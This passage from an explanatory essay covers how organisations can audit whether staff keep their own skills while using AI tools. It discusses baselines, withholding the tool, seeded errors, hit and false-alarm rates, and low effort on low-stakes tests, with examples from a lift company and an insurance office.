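The two totals differ partly because of the weights and partly because of the tool. If the company applied the outage weights to the marks earned with the tool, the gain would shrink from 14.5 points to 8. Switching to the marks earned without the tool would then turn that gain into a loss of 2.8. The tool therefore accounts for 10.8 of the 17.3 points between the totals. If the company made the two changes in the opposite order, the tool would account for 16.2 points, so the exact split is somewhat arbitrary.

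The marks for rare faults fell by five points both with and without the tool, so the tool apparently does not help with them. The director could have seen this decline in the inspector's marks, but rare faults have a weight of only 0.1, so it took just half a point off the monthly score. The decline may be a case of reallocation. If the company had stopped running practice sessions on rare faults because those faults hardly affected the score, the technicians would have got worse at them even if it had never bought the tool.

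The director might dispute the outage weights because reports, for example, could wait until the tool was working again. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the result is −3.5 instead of −2.8. No choice of weights would produce a gain, because none of the marks rose without the tool. But suppose the technicians' own writing had improved by ten points. The original outage weights would still give a loss of 0.8, while a director who gave writing half the weight and split the rest evenly could report a gain of more than three points. The company should therefore settle the weights before it sees the results.

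A little more arithmetic explains how a 20-point rise on routine faults can hide a fall in skill. Suppose the technicians used to diagnose 72 percent of routine faults correctly and would now manage 70 percent on their own. The tool alone gets 95 percent right. The technicians accept its suggestion without checking on 88 percent of jobs and ignore it on the other 12 percent. Their mark for routine faults is then:

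(0.88 × 95) + (0.12 × 70) = 83.6 + 8.4 = 92

The mark has risen from 72 to 92, but the test weight of the technicians' own skill has fallen from 1 to 0.12. If their skill dropped by another ten points, the mark for routine faults would fall by 1.2 points and the monthly score by about 0.7. An inspector who checks a sample of jobs would probably not notice the change.

Real technicians would not accept suggestions at random, but there is some evidence that a person's own skill matters less when they work with AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. A given advantage in solo ability raised the log-odds of a correct answer less than half as much with AI as without it (0.46 compared with 1.00). The 0.46 estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.24 to 0.77. The spread of ability between people also shrank by 59 percent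 with AI, partly because the best had little room to improve. Skill in working with the AI, as distinct from solo ability, also had a substantial effect on the results.

### Where the comparison with schools breaks down

Coaching changes the person who takes the test. A student who has learned to eliminate implausible answers can do so in every multiple-choice exam. An AI tool contributes its own work to the result and may leave the person's skill unchanged. If the lift technicians could still diagnose 72 percent of routine faults on their own, their mark with the tool would be just over 92. That gap of about 20 points between assisted and unassisted results would have appeared in the first week, even though nobody had lost any skill.

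Some gap is therefore normal wherever a tool is useful. The size of the gap shows how wrong the director would be to credit the technicians with the improvement, but it does not measure harm. To find out whether the technicians have lost skill, the company has to look at the change in their unassisted marks.

Subtracting the AI's solo score from the assisted result does not isolate the person's skill, because human and AI contributions do not simply add up. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people working alone answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly. Of the two AI models tested, both much weaker than current ones, GPT-4o got 71 percent right alone and Llama 3.1 8B got 39 percent. When people worked with the models, that 32-point difference shrank to about six points. Subtracting each model's solo score would therefore make people look far more skilled when they worked with the worse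 model.

Those participants could converse with the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* also analyses a second data set, in which 1,621 people received fixed AI advice with explanations. That setup is closer to the insurance office's, where the tool only issues recommendations. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. The people with advice also differed in how readily they deferred to the AI, in some tasks almost as much as they differed in judgement. Readiness to defer is thus another performance element, and whether it helps or hurts depends on how often the tool is right. A software update could therefore change a technician's score even if the technician and the scoring rules stayed the same. In a school, the test weights change only when someone changes the exam or the marking.

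The case for using AI is also stronger in lift repair than in an exam, because a repaired lift is useful whoever diagnosed the fault. An exam score is useful only for what it indicates about the student, so an inflated score is worthless.

### If the tool is always there

One objection to testing people without AI at all is that their unassisted ability doesn't matter if the tool is always there. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues compare current fears about language models with 1970s fears about calculators in classrooms, and consider the analogy a useful starting point. In *No, AI won't deskill students*, the newsletter writer carlolc argues that when we no longer needed to do long division by hand, we lost the ability but nothing we still had a use for. In the framework's terms, the inference weight of unassisted long division has fallen to zero.

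The psychologist David Perkins (1993) made a more ambitious version of the argument in *Person-plus*. He considers a student who keeps well-organised notes on medieval history. Psychologists usually count only what is in the student's head as learning, but Perkins suggests treating the student and the notebook as a single system, the "person-plus". He argues that what matters is how easily the system can find and use its knowledge, not where the knowledge is stored. Similarly, an engineer designing a bridge relies on tables, regulations and design software, so testing the engineer without them would be a poor way to assess the bridge.

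If Perkins is right, assisted performance is often the right thing to measure. *Partners in Cognition*, an earlier article by Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while people use it, from effects *of* it, which remain when they work without it. The lift company's monthly score measures effects with the tool, and those are the right effects to measure for a customer who wants working lifts.

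But Perkins's argument depends on easy access to the knowledge, and that access can fail. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, notes that outages are common, although it is unusual for all three to fail together. A company that relied on one of them and kept another as a backup would have had access to neither.

Access can also fail without anyone noticing, when the tool works but gives a wrong answer. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested this in *When calculators lie*, using the same device the objection relies on. They gave students an on-screen calculator programmed to show wrong answers to certain problems. In the first study it added 15 percent to the correct answer, so 1994 minus 1942 came to 60 instead of 52. Only 21 percent of the students who used it for that question repeated the calculation or overrode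 the answer. On a harder division problem, 7 percent did.

The researchers then increased the error to 120 percent, which made the answer to the subtraction 114. Some students saw this question as a word problem about their grandmother's age. This time 61 percent of calculator users showed suspicion on the subtraction, but still only 15 percent did so on the division. In a third study, the chance to win a gift card improved students' scores on other mathematics questions without making them more suspicious of the calculator. In all three studies, students with a better grasp of numbers were more likely to notice the errors, but they were no less likely to use the calculator.

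Real calculators hardly ever give a wrong answer unless the user presses a wrong key, so most people can safely trust them. AI tools make mistakes even when the user makes none, and the user's knowledge is often the only check. The calculator studies suggest that a skill can remain useful after a machine has taken over the task. They do not prove that teaching people more mathematics would make them better at catching errors, since students who are good with numbers may simply be more careful.

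Language models can also take over a wider range of skills than calculators could. Jackson, writing about AI in education, calls the comparison dangerously misguided. Calculators could do little more than arithmetic, and people who were bad at arithmetic could still function well. Someone who hands over reading, writing and diagnosis to a language model gives up much more.

Perkins also set a limit to the argument. Facts and formulas can stay in a book, but what Perkins calls higher-order knowledge should mostly be in people's heads, because they use it almost continuously during complex work and in many different settings. This knowledge includes strategies for solving problems and a sense of what counts as a good explanation. Part of this reasoning is dated, because a phone can now suggest strategies almost anywhere. But a technician still has to notice that a suggestion looks odd before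 asking for another. The lift company can safely leave the meanings of error codes in the manual, but its technicians probably need to know for themselves which faults to rule out first.

The calculator objection therefore succeeds for some roles and claims and fails for others, even within the same company:

| Role and claim | Does the objection succeed? |
| --- | --- |
| The company repairs lifts correctly in normal conditions. | Yes. The claim is about the technicians and the tool together. |
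| An office clerk produces clear job reports. | Yes. Mistakes are easy to correct, and reports can wait until an outage is over. |
| A technician knows what the error codes mean. | Yes, if there is a manual that works without the AI. |
| An on-call technician can free trapped passengers during an outage. | No. The tool is absent when the skill matters. |
| A supervisor can catch the tool's wrong diagnoses. | No, although the company should test this with seeded errors as well as unassisted work. |
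| An apprentice will be ready to supervise in five years. | No. The apprentice has to acquire the judgement that a supervisor needs. |

The company may not need all its technicians to manage without the tool. If it has 20, and one of a group of four is always on call, it could audit those four on whether they can cope in an outage and judge most of the others by their assisted work. But the four will eventually retire and apprentices will replace them, so the company should audit the apprentices too.

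## Building audit tasks and withholding the AI

The lift company has decided whom to audit and on which skills, but it still needs suitable tasks, a start date, and a way to take the tool away without leaving passengers stuck. Koretz and Béguin developed five designs for schools, which differ mainly in when audit questions first appear in an exam and what examiners can compare them with. Each can be adapted for the workplace, but these adaptations are untested.

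### Five designs

The simplest design puts audit questions in the exam from its first year and keeps them there. The first students answer them before anyone has had time to drill for the exam, so examiners learn how hard the audit questions are relative to the ordinary ones while no scores are inflated. In a workplace, the organisation can measure a similar baseline before it introduces the AI. If the insurance manager had planned ahead, each handler could have decided the same 40 old claims without help twice, once in the month before the office installed the tool and once a year later.

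The manager would have had to choose those claims before knowing which skills the tool would affect. If most of them depend on policy exclusions and the handlers later stop reading medical reports, the audit will miss the problem. Handlers may also remember the claims. To limit this effect in exams, Koretz and Béguin suggest giving the audit questions to only a sample of students in the first year, so that most students see them for the first time in the second. They expect the design to be most useful where examiners already know what the exam will leave out.

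A baseline also depends on consistent marking. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a 2010 dip in airport screeners' pass rates on their annual proficiency tests. Officials said the rates fell because the screening agency's own staff had replaced a contractor as examiners and marked less flexibly.

Examiners can make audit questions harder to memorise by writing several sets, calibrating them all in the first year and then rotating through them, one a year. The insurance manager could prepare three sets of claims, have the handlers decide all of them before the tool arrives, and reuse each set every third year. The sets have to differ in their incidental features, or practice on one will help with the next. Using three sets triples the work at the start. Giving each handler only one set would save time, but the manager would know less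 about how the sets compare in difficulty.

Many organisations will think of an audit only after people have used the AI for a year or two. Koretz and Béguin expect late starts to be common in schools too. An advantage of starting late is that examiners can see which questions recur and read the preparation books to find out what teachers are drilling, as the researchers in the New York pilots did. The insurance manager might see from computer logs that handlers no longer open the policy schedule when the tool recommends payment, and could then choose audit claims in which the schedule matters.

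An office with enough time could combine the two approaches by continuing to use a small baseline set and adding another set after two years, aimed at the habits that have developed by then. The old set shows how much the handlers' ability has changed since the start, so the manager can use it as a reference when judging how hard the new set is. This fails if the old claims have become familiar to the handlers.

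The remaining design has outsiders answer both the ordinary and the audit questions. Students in a place where the exam does not count can show how much harder the audit questions are for people who have not been drilled. An insurer could give both kinds of claims to a branch that does not have the tool yet. Suppose the handlers get 90 percent of ordinary claims right with the tool and 70 percent of audit claims right without it, while the branch gets 80 percent of the ordinary claims and 76 percent of the audit claims right. The audit claims are therefore about four points harder, and the other 16 points of the handlers' 20-point gap come from the tool's help, lost skill or both.

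That calculation assumes that the audit claims are harder by the same amount for both groups, which may be false if the branch deals mostly with cars. The branch also has little to gain from taking part, so its staff may not try hard. Koretz and Béguin know of a high-school trial in which most students left the difficult written questions blank. If outsiders make less effort on the audit tasks in particular, those tasks will look harder than they are and the manager will underestimate inflation.

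### Starting late

Suppose another branch bought the tool two years ago and has never tested anyone without it. In its first audit, the handlers get 90 percent of claims right with the tool and 72 percent of comparable claims right without it. No analysis of these results can show whether the handlers have become worse at working without the tool, because they might have scored 78 percent before it arrived and lost six points, or scored 66 percent and gained six.

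Examiners face a subtler version of this problem when they repeat some questions to compare one year's exam with the next. Teachers may have drilled those questions, so students can do better on them without knowing more, but examiners treat the improvement as a gain in knowledge. The inflation then becomes part of the scale, and audit questions that examiners add later seem harder than they are. A late audit may therefore underestimate total inflation, including the large rise that often occurs in the first few years of a new test.

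A late audit can still serve as a baseline for measuring later changes. If the branch's handlers score 68 percent without the tool a year later, on equally difficult claims, they have lost four points since the first audit, regardless of any change before it.

An audit can also compare groups, as the New York pilots did. Examiners can see which groups have the widest gap between their scores on ordinary and audit questions, even without knowing how large the gap was originally. Koretz and Barron tried something similar in Kentucky, comparing questions the state had reused with new ones. In three of four comparisons in mathematics, the new questions were relatively harder for schools with larger gains, though only modestly. There was no such pattern in reading. Koretz and Béguin think purpose-made audit questions would work better, because Kentucky's new questions were so similar to the old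 ones that drilling probably helped with both.

Comparing heavy users of the tool with light users could mislead, because weaker handlers may rely on it more and would then score lower even if it had done them no harm. It would be fairer to compare branches that received the tool at different times for an unrelated reason, such as when their software contracts expired.

Workplaces also keep their old work, which allows a step that Koretz and Béguin's designs don't include. The branch could have its current handlers decide again, without help, claims they had decided before the tool arrived. A senior colleague would mark the old and new decisions mixed together, without knowing which were which, so that a change in the marker's standards would not be mistaken for a change in the handlers' skill. The baseline will be rough because some handlers will remember a claim and some rules will have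 changed, but it is still much better than having none.

### Three ways to withhold the AI

An organisation can give people a separate test, switch the AI off for some real cases, or have people record their own answer before they see the AI's.

| | Simulated test | Random live cases | Own answer first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | High: staff leave their work, and experts must agree on the answers | Moderate: slower work and an extra check | Moderate: each case takes longer |
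| Realism | Low | High | High, except that people know help is coming |
| Risk to clients or patients | None | Real, unless someone checks the decision before it takes effect | Low, because the AI still contributes |
| Do people see it coming? | Usually | They cannot predict which case, but notice when it arrives | Yes, unless they do it so often that it becomes routine |

Of these, only a simulated test gives everyone the same cases, so it is the best for comparing people or including rare emergencies. The lift company could not wait for a real passenger to be trapped whenever it wanted to test an on-call technician. But people may behave differently when they know they are being watched. The US Transportation Security Administration tests its screeners by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests that local staff had been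 running at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. GAO reports that officials already doubted whether the local tests were staying secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise.

Using live cases avoids an artificial setting, but people must not choose which ones to do without the AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in an experiment with 57 software developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers submitted tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of their no-AI tasks.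 METR concluded that its estimate of how much AI speeds up developers was unreliable and probably too low.

The same thing could happen at a bank in India that, according to People Managing People's *Can You Measure Judgment?*, holds an AI-free working session on the first Friday of every month. The session may be good practice, but it would be a poor audit because staff could save their easiest work for it. The insurance office should therefore draw claims at random after assigning them to handlers, and count any that a handler swaps or leaves unfinished.

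Handlers also need to know why the recommendation is missing. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a study in which researchers withheld AI advice on two randomly selected tasks. It treats the missing advice and the instructions about it as a single intervention, because people inevitably find some explanation for why the advice is missing. A handler who assumes that the tool was unsure might take unusual care, and the audit would then overestimate normal competence. Telling everyone that the selection is random should reduce this risk.

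The main objection to using live cases is that clients are harmed by the extra errors. Suppose accuracy is 90 percent with the tool and 78 percent without it. If twelve handlers each decide five claims a month without the tool, the office should expect about seven extra wrong decisions among those 60 claims. A senior colleague can catch most of them by checking all 60 before any letter goes out. In a hospital, a missed tumour may be impossible to put right, so withholding a tool known to help would be hard to justify unless a second doctor reviews the case in time.

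Having the handler record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation largely avoids this problem. The handler may then revise the decision. This gives the office an unassisted and an assisted result for the same claim, as the researchers had for the medical experts who estimated tumour cells. The office can also check whether the revisions improved the decisions. Some employers already use the same sequence for training. People Managing People reports that junior staff at Shell produce a baseline analysis before they use AI.

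The results have two weaknesses. People may put less thought into an answer they can change a minute later. Having to think first may also make them better or more stubborn judges of the AI's advice, so the office should measure assisted performance on ordinary claims. The method suits work that ends in a clear decision. It would be impractical for a programmer who builds software with an AI over several days, who would have to do the job twice.

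For the insurance office, the best place to start is probably recording an answer first on a random sample of claims. The lift company needs a simulated test as well, because its claim is about emergencies.

### Lack of practice and secret AI use

A technician who has used the tool every day for a year may struggle to diagnose the first fault without it but do well by the fifth. An audit with only a few cases could mistake this temporary awkwardness for lost skill. Experiments may have the same problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports a second fraction experiment, with 585 participants, in which people who had just lost access to AI solved 71 percent of the test problems, compared with 77 percent for those who had never had it. Some of that difference might have faded with a little practice.

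The remedy is a few warm-up tasks that do not count. In 2015 the Transportation Security Administration added practice runs before its graded practical tests, after screeners complained that the tests caused anxiety and affected their performance. Pass rates improved, and officials credited the changes. But the agency had also spread the tests over the year, so it is unclear how much the practice contributed.

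A warm-up should be long enough for people to get used to the task but not so long that it becomes a training course. The company can check the length by plotting accuracy against the order of the cases. If the technicians are still improving when the scored cases begin, the warm-up was too short. The company should still keep the warm-up results, because on-call technicians don't get to practise before a real outage, and their performance on the first fault may matter most.

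An audit that measures only accuracy can miss differences in speed. When Wu and colleagues took away the simulated AI in their logic-puzzle experiment, the groups were equally accurate. But participants who previously had easy access to help took an average of 112 seconds to respond, compared with 92 seconds for those who had never had it.

Secret use of AI causes the opposite error, because it makes unassisted competence look better than it is. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a writing experiment in which an estimated 13 percent of the group without an AI assistant used AI anyway. The researchers had direct evidence for 6 percent and inferred the other 7 percent from abrupt jumps in word count among people who had left the page. Leaving the page proves little by itself, because 19 percent of the people with an assistant also left, compared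 with 31 percent of those without one.

The effect on an audit is easy to estimate. Suppose handlers are right about 90 percent of claims with AI and 70 percent without it, and they secretly use it on 13 percent of the audit claims:

measured result = (0.87 × 70) + (0.13 × 90) = 60.9 + 11.7 = 72.6

The gap appears to be 17.4 points instead of 20. Dividing 17.4 by 0.87 recovers the true gap only if the manager knows the rate of secret use and if secret users benefit from the AI as much as everyone else.

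The rate is hard to discover in practice. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Only 44 had noticed answers written by AI, but 60 percent of those with more than five years' experience had, so others had probably missed some. Five of the 44 used automated detectors, none of which is reliable in all circumstances. Nine found out because workers told them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) combines several clues, including records of people switching browser tabs and questions that check their attention.

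Clues in the text can't reveal AI use when the answer is a single click to pay or refuse a claim. For a simulated test, the manager can keep phones out of the room and provide computers without the tool. For live claims, the manager can check the tool's logs to see whether anyone opened the file in it, though the logs don't record whether someone consulted a chatbot on a phone. Asking handlers afterwards can also help, with a promise that an honest answer will have no consequences.

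### Planting errors for people to find

Seeded errors test whether people catch the AI's mistakes. A well-studied model for them is *threat image projection*, used in airport security. Schwaninger and Wales trace its principles to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button. If the threat was fictional, the system reveals this immediately and the screener examines the bag again without the added image. The system also records the images that screeners miss. In the United States and the European Union, screeners who miss too many must take extra training.

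Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined four years of results from a European airport, covering 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners. They compared these with 1,184 tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners whose hit rate, the share of projected threats detected, was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing such a test. An airport can therefore use the system to compare screeners. But screeners detected projected threats more often than real ones, so the airport should not assume that someone who detects 90 percent of the images would find 90 percent of real bombs.

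One reason may be that some images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate images for telltale flaws, and about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Another reason may be familiarity. The average hit rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images too often.

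The insurance office could avoid both problems by copying mistakes its tool has made and replacing the copies regularly. A manager would take a claim on which the tool was right, substitute a wrong recommendation with plausible reasons, and have the payment system hold the claim until someone restored the correct recommendation, so that the audit didn't cause a real mistake.

The errors should not be too obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced easily overlooked defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others misinterpreted evidence of a defect. An audit that used only visible failures would not have detected these mistakes.

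People Managing People warns that seeded errors can feel like entrapment to staff and recommends telling teams that the practice exists and why. Telling them should do little harm to the measurement as long as nobody knows which claims contain the errors, since airport screeners also know that the system is testing them.

Judging an individual takes a surprising number of seeded errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were challenging enough. On average it took 214 to reach 0.8, which they regard as the minimum when a result has consequences for someone. They used a standard formula to predict how reliability changes with the length of a test:

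new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the original reliability and k is the new length divided by the old. Cutting 100 images to ten makes k 0.1, so the reliability falls from 0.7 to 0.07 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.19. If the same is true of claims as of bags, an auditor would learn little about one handler from ten seeded errors, but could judge the office as a whole reasonably well from 120 spread over twelve handlers.

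### Why rare errors escape

The manager could collect results faster by putting errors in half the claims, but that would make handlers much more alert than usual. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the proportion of bags with a target from 50 to 1 percent quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. Trained radiologists and security officers also miss a larger share when targets are rare.

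Adding more checkers does not always help when the items they are looking for are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a study of data labeling in which only 10 percent of the items were targets, and the average person missed more than half of them. Combining more people's judgements did not help, because most of them were making the same mistake.

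Seeded errors should therefore be about as rare as real ones, which makes an audit slow. If a handler decides 200 claims a month and 2 percent contain a seeded error, collecting 100 results takes 25 months. Even 2 percent can be too many if the tool is wrong about only 1 percent of claims, because seeding then triples the number of errors the handler meets. It makes little difference if the tool is already wrong about 10 percent.

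Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10 percent of the ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that each contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials and raised no more false alarms. In another experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared more often in the extra trials.

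This is good news for an office that plans to keep seeding errors, as long as the seeds resemble the mistakes it most wants to catch. But the handlers will probably catch fewer of the tool's real mistakes than the audit suggests if those mistakes differ in kind from the seeded ones, or if the office stops seeding.

### Hits and false alarms

Suppose the insurance handlers catch 80 percent of the seeded errors in January and 60 percent in June. They may have become worse at recognising mistakes, or only more reluctant to override the tool. The catch rate alone can't distinguish the two, since a handler could catch every error by overriding every recommendation, including the correct ones. The manager therefore also needs the *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct recommendations that handlers wrongly override. To measure it, the senior colleague has to check a sample of claims without seeded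 errors.

In this example, the false-alarm rate falls from 10 percent in January to 4 percent in June. Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of *sensitivity*, or how well someone can tell errors from correct answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

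January: d′ = z(80%) − z(10%) = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

June: d′ = z(60%) − z(4%) = 0.25 − (−1.75) = 2.00

Sensitivity has hardly changed. If it had stayed at 2.12 while the false-alarm rate fell to 4 percent, the hit rate would still have dropped to about 65 percent. On this measure, reluctance to override the tool explains about 15 points of the 20-point drop in the hit rate.

Research on rare targets shows the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people became much less willing to report one, by 1.8 SDs on average, but their ability to tell whether a target was present did not reliably change. The shifts were largest in small studies, so the true average may be lower. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right.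 With rare targets, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. A handler who heard after each claim that the tool had been right might likewise stop looking.

The measure d′ depends on an assumption that may be wrong. It treats errors as if they were all about equally hard to spot, or at least no more varied than the correct cases. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 professional screeners to flag bags more readily than usual. Their d′ fell, although a request to be more cautious should not have made them worse at recognising weapons. An alternative measure allows for targets that vary more:

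dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence in harmless cases divided by its spread in cases with a target. If s is 1, dₐ equals d′. For X-ray screening, s is usually between 0.5 and 0.6.

With s at 0.5, the handlers' sensitivity falls from 1.88 to 1.43. Reluctance alone would have lowered their hit rate only to about 73 percent, so most of the fall in hit rate would be a real loss of ability. The same four percentages can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how much the errors vary. Sterchi and colleagues advise researchers to check the hit and false-alarm rates first. If both have moved in the same direction, they recommend calculating sensitivity with s at 1 and at 0.5. They caution that their results may not apply outside baggage screening. But an AI's mistakes range from an absurd payment to a subtle misreading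 of a policy, so the insurance manager should calculate both values and treat the cause as uncertain if they lead to different conclusions.

Perfect scores need a small adjustment because z is infinite at 100 percent. A common rule, which Caruso and colleagues use, replaces a perfect score on N cases with 1 − 1/(2N), so ten hits out of ten become 95 percent.

Airports often cannot make these calculations. The system that Buser and colleagues studied did not record proper false-alarm rates, because screeners also pull bags aside for oversized liquids and laptops that passengers forgot to take out. The insurance office has an easier task because its senior colleague already rechecks a sample of files every month. If the handlers can spot the tool's errors but are reluctant to override it, the manager should find out what happens when they do. If they have to fill in a long form, shortening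 it may help more than another course on spotting errors.

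## Whether people try when nothing depends on the result

An audit test has to be low-stakes so that nobody gains by preparing for it. But a handler who gains nothing by doing well also has little reason to think hard about the twentieth claim. If the results are poor, the manager cannot tell whether the handlers have lost skill or did not try hard. A reward would encourage them to try, but it would also encourage them to compare notes on the cases or secretly consult a chatbot.

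Wise and DeMars (2005), in *Low examinee effort in low-stakes assessment*, reviewed earlier research and linked low motivation to substantially lower scores. This link does not show that low effort causes low scores, because knowing little may itself make people stop trying. To separate the effects of effort and knowledge, researchers have to change how much people want to do well without changing what they know.

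### A surprise payment

For *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues gave a 25-minute mathematics test to tenth graders in two American high schools and four in Shanghai. Its 25 questions came from PISA, an international test that has no consequences for the students who take it. Just before the start, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group of American students $25 in one-dollar bills and said they would take back a dollar for every question a student got wrong or left blank. In Shanghai they used an equivalent sum in local currency. The students did not know about the money in advance, so it could not have affected how much they had studied.

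Gneezy's (2018) registration of the trial lists 447 American and 656 Shanghai students. Without payment, the Americans averaged about ten correct answers. In an earlier version of the paper, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) estimated that payment raised this average by 1.4 to 1.6 answers, or 0.20 to 0.23 SD. The Shanghai students did not improve significantly when paid. They may already have been trying hard, as the researchers believe, but they also had less room to improve because they averaged more than 20 correct answers without payment.

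The American gain is slightly larger than the lowest estimate of inflation in Texas reading scores, 0.18 SD. If students had tried as hard as the paid group in one year but only as hard as the unpaid group four years later, an audit could have shown that much inflation when there was none.

Much of the improvement came late in the test. Unpaid American students left more and more questions blank in the second half, and payment raised the share attempted there by about ten percentage points, but it made almost no difference to attempts in the first half. Payment also raised the share of attempted questions that students got right by about four points in each half. The paid students were therefore thinking harder as well as answering more questions, and an auditor who counted only blanks would have missed part of the effect.

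Payment helped most when a student's predicted score was near the American average. Students with very low predicted scores attempted more questions but got few more right, probably because they did not know the mathematics. In the insurance office, a payment might likewise help the handler who knows the flood exclusion but did not stop to think about it, though it would do little for the newcomer who never learned how exclusions work.

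### Answers that come too fast

Researchers can also look for low effort in how quickly people answer. A student who takes two seconds to answer a question that takes ten seconds to read must be guessing, so researchers set a minimum plausible time and count any faster answer as a *rapid guess*. Rapid guesses appear throughout low-stakes tests, whereas on important exams they tend to come at the end, when students run out of time.

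A few rapid guesses can do a lot of damage. Suppose a student would normally get 80 percent of four-option questions right but guesses on a tenth of them:

score = (0.9 × 80) + (0.1 × 25) = 72 + 2.5 = 74.5

The student loses 5.5 points, which is more than many training courses would add. In *Examinee Noneffort and the Validity of Program Assessment Results*, Wise and DeMars (2010) found that a modest amount of rapid guessing had a pronounced effect on the results of each of three common ways of evaluating educational programmes. Their remedy, motivation filtering, leaves out people who show too little effort. *An Application of Item Response Time* (2006) introduces a less drastic remedy, a scoring model that keeps those people but discounts their rapid guesses when estimating their ability.

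Effort can fall within a month. *Changes in rapid-guessing behavior over a series of assessments* (2007) describes university students who took eight tests over four weeks and received course points for finishing them, regardless of their scores. The researchers varied the order of the tests. When a given test came in the first week, students made fewer rapid guesses and scored higher than when it came in the fourth. Adjusting for rapid guessing reduced the difference in scores. An office that audited its staff every month might see a similar decline and mistake it for lost skill.

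### Steady effort and changing effort

Consider a handler who decides 78 percent of audit claims correctly when thinking, but guesses on 10 percent of them. A claim is either paid or refused, so about half the guesses are right:

first year: (0.9 × 78) + (0.1 × 50) = 75.2

The result is 2.8 points too low. The handler then improves to 82 percent but still guesses just as often:

second year: (0.9 × 82) + (0.1 × 50) = 78.8

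This result is 3.2 points too low, but the measured gain of 3.6 points is close to the true gain of four. Most of the error cancels, as Klein and colleagues assumed when they compared gains in Texas. A little remains because guesses don't improve with skill, so if people guess on a tenth of the claims each time, any measured change is a tenth too small.

Now suppose the handler's skill stays at 78 percent, but the share of guesses rises from 10 to 25 percent. The manager records a drop in the score from 75.2 to 71, even though the handler is as skilled as before.

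There is no obvious reason why preparing for a state exam would make students try less on a separate national test, but using an AI tool could make people try less on an audit done without it. Someone who has had instant answers for a year may find working without them more tedious than before. The audit would then show the largest apparent loss of skill among the people who had used the tool most, even if they had only become less patient.

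### Three problems without the chatbot

The best evidence on this comes from Liu and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. It reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, including the two fraction experiments mentioned earlier. In each, participants worked through a series of problems, and some had a chatbot in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments the chatbot already had the problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. The researchers then removed the chatbot, and everyone did the same three final problems alone.

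Participants earned the same amount no matter how many problems they got right. They could press a button to skip a problem, and the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

In the first experiment, people whose chatbot had been taken away solved 57 percent of the final problems and skipped 20 percent, while a control group that had never had it solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. These are large differences after about ten minutes with a chatbot, but the experiment had a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 controls but only six of the 191 chatbot users. The weakest participants were therefore removed from the control group but remained in the chatbot group.

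If none of the excluded people would have solved any of the final problems, including them would have brought both groups' averages to about 55 percent and eliminated the gap. That is unlikely, but the first experiment cannot show how large the true gap was.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 recruits. Everyone began with three easy problems and no help, and the researchers used those to decide whom to exclude, removing about 12 percent of one group and 13 percent of the other. The controls also had a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, which disappeared before the final problems. The gap shrank to the 71 percent against 77 mentioned earlier. The smaller gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it was about the same size among people who had solved all three easy problems (78 percent against 85). But the difference in skipping,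 10 percent against 7, could easily be due to chance.

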